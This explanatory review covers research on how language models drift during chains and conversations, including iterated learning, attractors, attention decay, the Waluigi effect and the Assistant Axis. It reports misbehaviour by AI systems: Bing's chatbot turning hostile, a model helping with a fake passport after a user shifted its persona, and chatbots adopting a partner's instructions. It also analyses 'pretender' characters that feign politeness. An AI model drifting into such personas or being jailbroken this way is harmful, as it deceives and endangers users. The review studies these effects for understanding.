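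For a language model, temperature plays a similar role. Imagine a model whose one-token answers at temperature 1 have exactly the posterior probabilities. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At temperature 0.5, the restaurant chain settles at 68% instead of 60%. Near temperature 0 the model always gives the best guess, and the chain settles at 95%. Even a perfectly Bayesian model would thus end at its prior only at temperature 1. (With longer answers, temperature acts on each token separately, and its effect on the whole answer is harder to work out.)

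Removing the randomness can also trap a chain. If each message identifies the speaker's hypothesis with certainty, every learner adopts that hypothesis and the chain never leaves it. The outcome then depends entirely on the starting point, as it does when greedy paraphrasing falls into a cycle.

### Reading a prior off a chain

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses the theorem to estimate GPT-4's prior, by running chains on the model and treating their end points as samples from that prior. In one task, the prompt gave a man's current age and asked how old he would live to be. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and put it into a fresh prompt. There were 100 chains of 12 steps each, all run at temperature 1.

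They compared the results with priors that psychologists had obtained from people in the same way. For lifespans, box-office takings, cake baking times and three other everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. The distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately. They made these comparisons by eye, because the human data were available only as published plots. Resemblance to people does not establish that the chain recovered GPT-4's own prior.

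Zhu and Griffiths ran a better check using a task about causes. They told GPT-4 how often a gene was active with and without a certain protein, then asked it to estimate how often the gene would be active in new samples. After recovering a prior from chains, they collected separate judgments on samples of other sizes. They then calculated how a Bayesian would have answered with each of three priors: the recovered one, a flat one that treats all strengths of cause as equally likely, and one that favours few, strong causes.

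The recovered prior did only slightly better than the flat one. When the protein promoted activity, its typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the flat prior. When the protein prevented activity, the recovered prior correlated better with GPT-4's answers (0.79 compared with 0.72) but had a slightly larger error (0.27 compared with 0.26). The chains may have recovered something that GPT-4 uses elsewhere, but the evidence is weak. Zhu and Griffiths also obtained a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI, but they did not check that estimate in this way.

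The most surprising result was for coins. GPT-4 read the outcome of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. A program then simulated ten tosses of a coin with that bias for the next prediction. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails, as chains of human participants had done. If the chains ended at GPT-4's prior, it would expect most coins to be completely biased, which would be odd.

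Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found an explanation that involves no prior. Suppose the model merely copies the observed proportion, answering 70 when it reads about seven heads in ten. The number of heads then follows the chain

$$\omega_i \sim \text{Binomial}\!\left(10,\ \frac{\omega_{i-1}}{10}\right).$$

Chance moves the number of heads up and down until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. The expected number of heads never changes, so a chain that starts with three heads ends at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. If $\theta$ is the proportion of heads, each round multiplies the expected value of $\theta(1-\theta)$ by 0.9. After 12 rounds it is 28% of its starting value, so most chains are at or near an extreme. A model with no prior about coins would therefore have produced roughly the pattern that Zhu and Griffiths interpreted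 as a prior.

To tell the two explanations apart, Cui and Yu varied the starting number of heads. Chains should reach the same distribution from every start if the model is sampling from a posterior, but not if it is copying. GPT-4o-mini's results were consistent with copying, as its share of chains ending at all heads rose in line with the starting proportion. Chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled into bell-shaped distributions around one half from every start, while those from Llama-3.1-70B tended towards low proportions. In the lifespan task, all the models converged to much the same distribution whatever the starting age.

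A model can pass this test without being a Bayesian sampler. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every start, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only state the chain could get stuck in. Cui and Yu accept that this result comes from the procedure and not from a belief in two-headed coins. More generally, any Markov chain with a single stationary distribution eventually stops depending on where it started, including the best-guess chain that settled at 95% good. Failing the test therefore refutes the theory for that model and task, but passing it doesn't show what the stationary distribution represents.

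Even the bell-shaped results are ambiguous. A learner with a flat prior over a coin's bias might report the average of the posterior instead of a sample from it. After $k$ heads in ten tosses, it would answer $(k+1)/12$. A chain of such learners settles around one half with a standard deviation of 0.22, although the flat prior has a standard deviation of 0.29. Anyone who applied the theorem would wrongly conclude that the learners expected fairly balanced coins. The distinction between averages and samples also matters for GPT-4, because Zhu and Griffiths scored its causal judgments against posterior averages, while their chains require samples.

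Testing the prediction that chains end at the model's prior still requires a measurement of the prior that does not come from the chain. If the end point is the only evidence about the prior, no result could contradict the prediction. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes one approach, which is to extract the prior and posterior implied by a model's predictions and check whether that prior matches the one the model states when asked.

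The lifespan task allows an even simpler test. If a man who lives to age $L$ is equally likely to be met at any age from 1 to $L$, the chance of meeting him at age 1 is $1/L$. A Bayesian sampler asked many times about a one-year-old would therefore answer $L$ with probability proportional to $P(L)/L$. Multiplying the observed frequencies by $L$ and rescaling gives the prior in a single step. This estimate would then predict the chain's final distribution before the chain is run.

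### Telephone games with whole texts

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains on ordinary text. They avoided the idea of a prior because they doubted that language models have priors in the way people do. They gave six models 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Depending on the task, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. In the continuation task, only the continuation went to the next participant. They ran five chains of 50 generations for each combination of model, task and starting text, at temperature 0.8.

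One starting text was an angry message to someone who is "no friend of mine", complaining about insults to a Vietnam veteran. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the message still ended a friendship over those insults, but much more politely. After 50 rounds of inspiration, it was an appeal for authentic human connection. After 50 continuations, it was a tribute to a dead friend.

At each generation, software scored the text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues plotted the final score of each chain against its initial score and fitted a straight line:

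$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0.$$

If another 50 generations would act on the scores in the same way, one can apply the line again and again. For $|s| < 1$, the scores then approach the value that the line leaves unchanged,

$$y^* = \frac{I}{1-s},$$

which is the attractor's position. Its strength is $1-|s|$. For example, an intercept of 0.4 and a slope of 0.2 give a position of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8. If the slope is 0, the final score doesn't depend on the initial one, and the strength is 1.

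Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors, followed by taking inspiration from it and then rephrasing it. The estimated difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was 0.22 to 0.42. In another experiment, on Llama-3-8B, the instructions ranged from "very minor" to "radical" changes, and freer instructions again produced stronger attractors for every property except length. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and fell quickly to almost zero.

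All the fitted lines had slopes that imply an attractor, but chains can produce such a slope without converging. The strength measures only how little the final score depends on the initial score. A model that replaced each text with a random page from a library would have a slope near 0 and a strength near 1, although its chains would never settle. For the two Llama models, final positivity scores formed two separate peaks. The line still gives a single position, which may lie between the peaks, where few texts end.

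The strength is also a poor measure of how quickly a chain approaches the attractor. If each generation keeps a fraction $r$ of the distance to the attractor, then $s = r^{50}$. Both $r = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$ give a strength above 0.99, although their half-lives are one generation and almost seven. A strength of 0.5 corresponds to a half-life of 50 generations, the full length of the experiment.

Perez and colleagues made one real forecast by fitting the lines to only the first 10 generations and comparing the predicted attractors with the texts at generation 50. The scores had moved in the predicted direction, and their spread seemed to match the predicted strength of the attractors. This is promising, but they judged the match by eye and did not compare the forecast with a simple alternative, such as assuming that nothing changes after generation 10.

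### Does each instruction have its own prior?

The theorem can account for the order of the tasks. A careful paraphrase preserves almost everything in the message, so the prior has little influence at each step and the chain moves toward it slowly. A continuation only has to fit the preceding text, so the prior has more influence.

But the three tasks ended in different places, which should not happen if the prior is a property of the model alone. Positivity settled higher for inspiration and continuation than for rephrasing, by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The theorem could still hold if each instruction has its own prior, which is reasonable, since a request for an original text probably calls up different material from a request for a paraphrase. A forecast would then require a new measurement for every prompt. Fine-tuning also shifts the end point. Instruction-tuned models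 had attractors at shorter and more difficult texts than their base versions did.

In repeated translation, it is also easy to mistake losing the original for approaching an attractor. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate 450 English documents into another language and back, 100 times. A larger model checked how many of the original facts survived. The loss was small with French, German or Dutch as the second language and largest with Thai. In one Thai chain run by Llama-3.1-8B, the original news item was about a lorry driver fined because slabs had fallen on a passing car worth £50,000. By round 100, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

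In harder versions, two or more models took turns and each round passed through several languages. With French and Thai, 6.3% of the facts survived 10 rounds. Adding Chinese and German lowered the share to 5.4%, while adding a third model to the French and Thai chain raised it to 7.5%. By round 100, all three versions had reached 4%. A score near zero means only that the text no longer matches its source, so the chains could have ended at hundreds of unrelated stories rather than converging on one.

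Temperature had a large effect. In French chains run at almost zero temperature, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, but at temperature 1 it kept falling. The low-temperature chains seem to have stopped close to their own starting texts, which rules out a common end point. A learner that always picks its best guess would behave the same way if it received a nearly complete message.

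### Lighthouses and cathedrals

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran the loops between text and images that ended in 12 visual motifs, in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. One model drew an image from a text, and another model's description of the image became the next text. They ran the loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied opening prompts at every temperature tested. One chain began with a story about a prime minister poring over a peace deal, moved to people reading in a library, and ended at a luxurious red room. Others ended at stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night.

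The number 12 deserves little weight. It comes from clustering the final descriptions from all temperatures together, using a procedure that divides any collection into groups. The same procedure found 14 or more groups at each temperature separately, and combining the temperatures could not reduce that number if the groups were distinct motifs. The resemblance among the pictures is better evidence, and similar scenes appeared with other pairs of models.

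Hintze and colleagues suspect that the motifs come from the training data, which would make them something like a visual prior, but they did not measure that prior separately. The instruction may also have contributed, because it asked for a description of at most 50 words "in vivid, artistic terms", which seems likely to favour dramatic lighting. The theorem also assumes that whoever interprets the data knows how they were produced. Here one model drew the images and another described them, so the end point depends on both models and may not be the prior of either. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from round to round, and the choice of drawing model for only 0.2%.

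Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* reports that in a few longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the images became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another motif several hundred rounds later. Such switches could not happen if the twelve attractors were permanent, but the theorem allows them because a chain that has settled still moves between hypotheses. If switches take hundreds of rounds, however, the mix of motifs at round 100 may still depend on the opening prompts and could be quite different from the long-run mix.

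## Why a model's own words change what it says next

In an ordinary conversation, unlike in a transmission chain, the model receives its instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies again at every turn. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this growing record should change the model's behaviour. The instructions may lose influence as other text accumulates. The model may treat the conversation as evidence about which character is speaking, or it may build on its own earlier mistakes. Each of these would produce drift, but at different speeds and towards different end points.

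### Attention decay

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, the text that an operator places before a conversation to set the chatbot's behaviour. For example, one copy had to be joyful and the other had to reply only in French. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and had the model answer again. A short program scored each answer. For the French prompt, it estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

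Across 200 conversations, LLaMA-2-70B followed its own prompt less and less. It also increasingly followed its partner's prompt, which it had never received. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%.

To explain the decline, Li and colleagues looked at attention. When a model computes the next token, it combines information from all the earlier tokens, using weights that add up to 1. Let $\pi(t)$ be the share of this weight that falls on the system prompt when the text is $t$ tokens long. If the model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of $s$ tokens would receive

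$$\pi(t) = \frac{s}{t}.$$

A 100-token prompt would receive 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000. Unlike the decline in the two-state chain, this one has no fixed half-life. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, and the share approaches zero.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the measured share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped between replies. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They prove that in a simplified transformer, if the vectors representing the prompt lie in a narrow cone, everything the model then writes stays close to that cone. The vectors for a user's words can point outside the cone and widen it. If this explanation is right, drift should depend on how much text the user adds and hardly at all on how much the model writes. Twenty short exchanges should therefore cause much more drift than one very long reply.

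The mathematics doesn't closely match real conversations. One result shows that random user tokens will almost certainly widen the cone to the whole space once there are somewhat more than $4D$ of them, where $D$ is the number of entries in each vector. For LLaMA-2-70B, $D$ is 8,192, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times the model's context window.

The link between attention and drift is also uncertain, and Li and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter model, but their main attention plot shows a single attention head in the 7-billion-parameter model, over 12 conversations. A shrinking share of attention to its own prompt can explain why a model stops following that prompt, but explaining why it starts to follow its partner's prompt requires a further assumption.

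Their remedy, split-softmax, replaces $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20% and 1% becomes 10%. If $\pi$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, then $\pi^k$ falls in proportion to $1/t^k$, so split-softmax slows the decline but doesn't stop it. When both methods lowered accuracy on a knowledge test by the same amount, split-softmax kept the model following its prompt at least as well overall as repeating the prompt before the user's messages. It worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse late in the conversation.

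Newer models still drift, and reminders only partly prevent it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about the school day. Repeating the full description of the student cut the estimated rate of drift by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22 to 27%. The estimated rate fell by 87% when another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the opening of the conversation and wrote a short correction.

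If lost attention were the whole problem, the full description should have worked best, because it puts the most persona text next to the reply. But the tailored corrections targeted the same 18 symptoms that Leins and colleagues used to score drift, so they could have worked whatever the cause of the drift.

### Earlier text as evidence about a character

A language model learns to predict how texts continue, and the beginning of a text carries information about who is writing. After several rude replies from one speaker, a good predictor assigns a higher probability to another rude reply. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) expressed this idea as a formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

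Let $c$ be a character, $c'$ its absence and $x$ the text so far. The odds $o(c \mid x)$ are the probability that the text comes from $c$ divided by the probability that it does not. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log o(c \mid x) = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The first term is the prior and the second is the evidence. If the text contains $N$ examples that all fit the character, each should add the same amount of evidence. Earlier experiments had found slower growth, so Bigelow and colleagues discounted the evidence by a power of $N$:

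$$\log o(c \mid x) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m .$$

Here $b$ is the prior, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ is the discount. The last term represents activation steering, in which experimenters add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a character, and $m$ is the strength of that push.

Take $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering. The character's probability is 5% after 9 examples, 27% after 25, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. The crossover, where the character becomes more likely than not, comes at

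$$N^* = \left[-\frac{b + a\,m}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the crossover from 36 examples to 16. An experiment that stopped at nine examples would show almost no effect, even though the character would become dominant soon afterwards. If the evidence keeps favoring the character, its probability approaches 1, and the prior affects only how long this takes.

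To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist might. They measured the probability that the next answer from Llama-3.1-8B would match the character. They fitted the four parameters for each character and predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossovers. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation for crossovers was 0.91. The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B equally well, but that model took on the characters after only a few examples.

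These predictions covered unseen conditions, but forecasting a conversation would require a different kind of prediction. Most of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the formula mainly had to interpolate between neighbouring strengths. The fit used every context length, so it did not test whether results from short contexts predict those from long ones. The curves also describe averages over 100 random sequences of examples, and they fail under strong steering, where the answers approach chance.

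The main difference from ordinary conversation is that the experimenters wrote the evidence and made all of it favour one character. A conversation partner can do something similar. In the experiment with the two chatbots, the joyful copy filled the context with joyful text, which may be why the other copy took on its partner's prompt. The effect is less obvious when the model writes the evidence itself.

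### Mistakes that stay in the context

Researchers isolate the effect of a model's own words by keeping the user's messages and changing the model's earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) did this with real conversations and four models. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers at least as good as those based on the full history. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality only modestly, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

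Sometimes a model's earlier replies made its later ones worse. One user received code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and then asked for code for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. A second model, acting as judge, found errors of this general kind in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues retested 96 of these cases with the earlier replies replaced by filler of the same length, and the judge no longer found the problem in any of them.

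They conclude that the content of the replies causes these errors, not the length of the context. That is probably right, but the test was easy to pass, because a random Wikipedia passage contains no false claim about the user's topic that the model could repeat. An unplanned result in one rerun is more telling. GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, so it had treated the filler as its own words.

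*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) measured the effect on tasks with scorable answers. Li, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations, the final score rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, it rose by 0.069 when the word appeared once per reply and by 0.068 when it was repeated to match the original length, which again rules out length as the explanation.

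They then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement helped, but most replacements changed nothing. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since they tried about six replacements per conversation and a failed conversation may improve when rerun. A check on Qwen3-14B did find that replacement helped more than rerunning alone. If a few replies cause most of the harm, a per-turn rate of drift may describe the average across many conversations but fit few individual ones.

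A single mistake in a model's context can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems of moderate difficulty along with one or two incorrect solutions, and accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of competition problems from 2024, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. A second wrong solution did not lower GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy further on these problems. On general-knowledge questions, however, its accuracy fell from 59% to 23% with one wrong solution and to 13% with two.

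Cheng and colleagues also had models solve a puzzle by combining four numbers to make 24, because this let them compare the structure of the answers. New attempts resembled the wrong solution in the context, even when it was labeled as wrong. The wrong solutions came from the best open-weight models in the test, so a model can be influenced by a mistake it didn't write.

The two-state chain gives a rough forecast from these figures. Suppose that GPT-OSS-20B keeps revising its latest solution to a competition problem, repairing a wrong one with probability 0.175 and spoiling a right one with probability $b$. Its accuracy settles at $0.175/(0.175 + b)$, which is below the original 52% if $b$ exceeds about 0.16. Cheng and colleagues found that this model did get worse with repeated revision, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts improved its accuracy. But they describe the decline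 as gradual, whereas the chain with $b$ just above 0.16 covers half the distance to its settled level in less than two rounds. A single pair of probabilities is probably too simple for a mixture of easy and hard problems.

Carryover can preserve good behaviour as well as bad. Correct solutions in the context generally raised accuracy, and *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) finds that both the presence and the absence of a behaviour tend to persist from one turn to the next. Carryover alone therefore doesn't explain why a well-behaved model would drift towards bad behaviour.

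### Are bad characters absorbing states?

Cleo Nardo offered an explanation in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), an essay named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. A prompt that describes a polite assistant fits both a sincerely polite character and one who is only pretending, and Nardo treats the model as a mixture of the two. A polite reply is consistent with both characters, but a rude reply permanently rules out the sincere one. Nardo therefore conjectures that pretenders are attractors and that a long enough conversation will end in one. In Markov-chain terms, the pretender would be an absorbing state, which the chain can enter but never leave.

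Nardo's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. In a collection of its conversations from early 2023, the chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again. A follow-up post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, calls Nardo's claim the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture and distinguishes it from the Waluigi effect itself, the claim that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.

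The conjecture does not follow if the model updates correctly. Let $p_k$ be the current probability of character $k$, and $P_k(s)$ the probability that this character writes sentence $s$. A model that samples from the mixture writes $s$ with probability $P(s) = \sum_k p_k P_k(s)$. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of character $k$ is $p_k P_k(s)/P(s)$. Averaged over everything the model might write, this is

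$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{p_k P_k(s)}{P(s)} = p_k \sum_s P_k(s) = p_k .$$

The expected posterior probability of each character equals its current probability, however many sentences the model writes, so the posterior is a martingale. If the characters differ enough that one could eventually tell from the text which is speaking, each posterior ends near 0 or 1. Its average is still the prior, so the share of conversations that settle on a character must equal that character's prior probability. The iterated-learning theorem also leads to the prior, but it describes a single chain that keeps moving between hypotheses instead of many conversations that each settle on one character.

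For example, suppose a reserved character has a prior of 0.9 and writes a warm sentence with probability 0.6, while an effusive character has a prior of 0.1 and writes one with probability 0.8.

| Next sentence | Probability | New probability of the effusive character |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 | 0.08/0.62 = 0.129 |
| Not warm | 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38 | 0.02/0.38 = 0.053 |
| Average | | 0.62 × 0.129 + 0.38 × 0.053 = 0.10 |

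The effusive character's probability rises more often than it falls, but the falls are larger. Across many conversations, 62% of sentences are warm at both the first turn and the hundredth. Individual conversations still change. One in ten becomes effusive, a share set by the prior, and the others become more reserved. In those that become effusive, each sentence adds about 0.09 to the character's log-odds on average, so it takes about 24 sentences to reach even odds. Conversations settle faster when the two characters differ more.

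Nardo's argument also assumes that the pretender can do anything the sincere character does, but the sincere character can't do everything the pretender does. Suppose that the pretender has a prior of 0.1 and is rude in 20% of its replies, while the sincere character is never rude. The first reply then has a 0.02 probability of being rude. A rude reply raises the pretender's probability to 1, and a polite reply lowers it to 0.082. Weighted by how likely each reply is, the pretender's average probability is still 0.10.

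This asymmetry makes the pretender a truly absorbing state, so the sincere character can never return after a rude reply. One rude reply is enough to identify the pretender, while polite replies only gradually make sincerity more likely. After ten polite replies, the risk that the next one is rude has fallen from 2% to 0.24%, and only 10% of conversations ever turn rude, however long they run. If the risk stayed at 2%, 87% would turn rude within 100 replies. Researchers could use transcripts to test whether the risk falls or stays constant, although differences between users can also make the average risk fall over time.

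Even when a model updates correctly, its behaviour can drift if the characters themselves change. If the pretender stays rude after its first rude reply, the share of rude replies rises from 2% to 10%. In that case, the share can't rise above the prior probability of the pretender.

The ceiling would disappear if the model had a short memory. Suppose the model takes in only the last ten replies, and a pretender stays rude once exposed. The risk then never falls below 0.24% per reply, so every conversation eventually turns rude, half of them within about 265 replies. Nardo's conclusion holds in this case, but current models can take in far more than ten replies.

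### When the average does move

For the average belief to drift towards one character, the model must sample differently, update incorrectly or receive text from outside.

Changing how the model samples can make the effusive character more likely. Under greedy decoding, the model in the warm-sentence example always writes a warm sentence, because that is the more probable option. Each warm sentence multiplies the odds of the effusive character by 4/3, so it becomes the more likely character after eight sentences and reaches a probability of 97% after twenty. The character then appears in every conversation instead of the expected tenth. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has a milder effect, raising its average probability after one sentence from 0.10 to 0.108.

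Incorrect updating can do the same. If the model counted each of its own sentences as two pieces of evidence, the average would rise to 0.113 after one sentence. There is little reason to expect a chatbot to update exactly, because developers train it further to produce replies that people rate highly, not only to match the frequencies of real text. The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula also departs from Bayes' rule, since their models gave later examples less weight than earlier ones.

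A user's messages break the balance because the average covers only sentences that the model samples itself. The user may write something at every turn to which the model assigns low probability. The partner's messages in the experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues were outside input of this kind, so the results cannot show whether a model would drift on its own.

Researchers have tested the martingale property directly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used it to examine how models learn from examples in a prompt, and He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, cite their work as evidence against the Bayesian account. He and colleagues themselves studied what happens when a model reasons at length about a question or debates it with a copy of itself. A judge model read off the probability that the text expressed at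 the start and at the end. They then fitted the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon,$$

where $\Delta b$ is the change in belief. For a Bayesian, the starting belief should not predict the change, so $\beta_1$ should be zero. They found positive values across many models and prompts, on forecasts, moral and political questions and decisions about scientific papers. Models that leaned towards yes tended to move further towards yes, and on forecasting questions a higher $\beta_1$ went with lower accuracy.

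This is good evidence of miscalibration but not yet of persona drift, because the beliefs were about a question, not the speaker's character. A model that opens cautiously and concludes firmly would also appear to become more entrenched, even if its underlying probability never changed. The slope $\beta_1$ also misses any shift that is the same for every starting belief. If all beliefs moved five points in the same direction, $\beta_1$ would be zero, but the martingale property would still fail. Persona drift could well be such a shift, with models moving towards the same character wherever they start. It would then appear in the intercept $\beta_0$, which the Martingale Score leaves out.

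## Persona drift measured over the turns of a conversation

To tell whether a model's character changes during a conversation, and not only its beliefs about a question, researchers need to score that character at every turn. They do this by questioning the model, having judges rate its replies, or measuring its internal activations. Each method can show drift even when the character has not changed.

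### Turning drift into a number

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, question the model. Their system generates conversations between an invented client and an adviser, both played by language models. Before the conversation starts, the client model answers questions about the client's worries, emotions and motives. It answers the same questions again at turn $t$. An embedding model $E$ turns each answer $A$ into a vector, and the drift is

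$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\!\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right).$$

An unchanged answer scores 0, and an answer with nothing in common with the original scores about 1.

The drift score $1-\cos$ measures an answer's distance from the first answer but not the direction of the change, so it counts ordinary variation as drift. For vectors of length 1, the score is half the squared distance. If answers fluctuate around a fixed average with variance $\sigma^2$, and each turn keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous turn's deviation, the expected drift at turn $t$ is roughly $\sigma^2(1-\varphi^t)$. With $\varphi = 0.8$, the curve reaches about half its final height after three turns and then levels off, even though the average persona never moved. To show movement towards another character, one has to check that different conversations move in the same direction.

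Luo and Laban also found that part of the drift comes from how the program running the conversation formats its history. They ran 20-message conversations at temperature 0 and gave the client model the history either as an ordinary transcript with role names or with every message labelled as the model's own or its partner's. The labels lowered GPT-4o-mini's average drift by 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. They had a much larger effect on echoing, in which a speaker slips into its partner's role. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini talked to each other, human raters found echoing in 82% of the conversations that used the ordinary transcript and in none of those that used the labels.

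Judges can rate a persona from the conversation itself, without asking the model about it. For their simulated student with ADHD, Leins and colleagues had four models rate every four-turn segment on 18 symptoms, from 0 to 3 each, for a maximum of 54. They cite earlier studies by their own group in which models described their persona consistently when asked but showed less and less of it unprompted, a kind of drift that test questions would miss. Ratings, however, can suggest drift that hasn't happened. A student who described losing her homework at turn 3 has little reason to describe it again at turn 20, so her score falls even if her character is the same.

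### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal measure of persona drift in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. It answered 240 questions as each character under five instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers discarded those in which it hadn't.

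While a model processes a token, it computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers, its activations. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the answers for a character, which gave them one vector $r_k$ for each role that the model had fully adopted. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers, given without instructions or with instructions such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference between the ordinary vector and the average of the $K$ role vectors:

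$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k .$$

The position of a reply is the projection of its average activation onto $v$. High values mean the model is close to its default assistant character.

There is good evidence that this direction is meaningful. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the characters differ most, gave a similar direction in all three models (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer). In Llama, the reviewer and the consultant are at the assistant end of the axis, and the ghost, the bard and the leviathan are at the other. Moving the activations along the axis also changes behaviour. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named its developer, Alibaba, but it claimed to have been born in São Paulo after its activations were moved away from the assistant end. Moving them a long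 way often produced mystical or theatrical prose. However, all the directions that separate characters together account for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and the axis is only one of those directions.

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues ran conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They invented five users for each domain and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the whole experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 playing the user. The model under study had no system prompt.

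In coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed near the assistant end. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they ended much further from it, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted in writing, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophy.

These curves probably overstate the drift that ordinary users would cause. The simulated users were told that their purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in their partner, and one of the philosophical users was a media artist who treats chats as collaborative world-building. Each average also includes only the conversations that reached that turn, so the late part of a curve may describe a different set of conversations from the early part.

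### Does the latest message decide the position?

Lu and colleagues then asked what moves a model along the axis. For each model, they embedded 15,000 user messages and fitted a linear regression to predict the position of the next reply from the message alone. $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was between 0.53 and 0.77. When they used the message to predict how far the reply had moved from the previous one, $R^2$ was only 0.10. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on where the model was before.

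If they are right, the conversation is a driven system, with no half-life or end point independent of its input. Changing the subject would bring the model back to its original persona, and predicting drift would require predicting what the user will write.

The content of the messages fits this account. Replies were far from the assistant end after users demanded that the model reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience is like, requested a specific authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress. Replies stayed close to that end after users requested checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice.

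In one conversation, Qwen's position moved in both directions. It dropped as Qwen began to comply with a user's request to play a broker of insider information. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, and requests for explanations of ordinary investing raised it. Once its position was back in the normal range, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had complied with every earlier such request. Lu and colleagues call this evidence of an "Assistant attractor", but the user's questions moved Qwen back. A test for an attractor would have to follow the jailbreak with messages that favour neither character.

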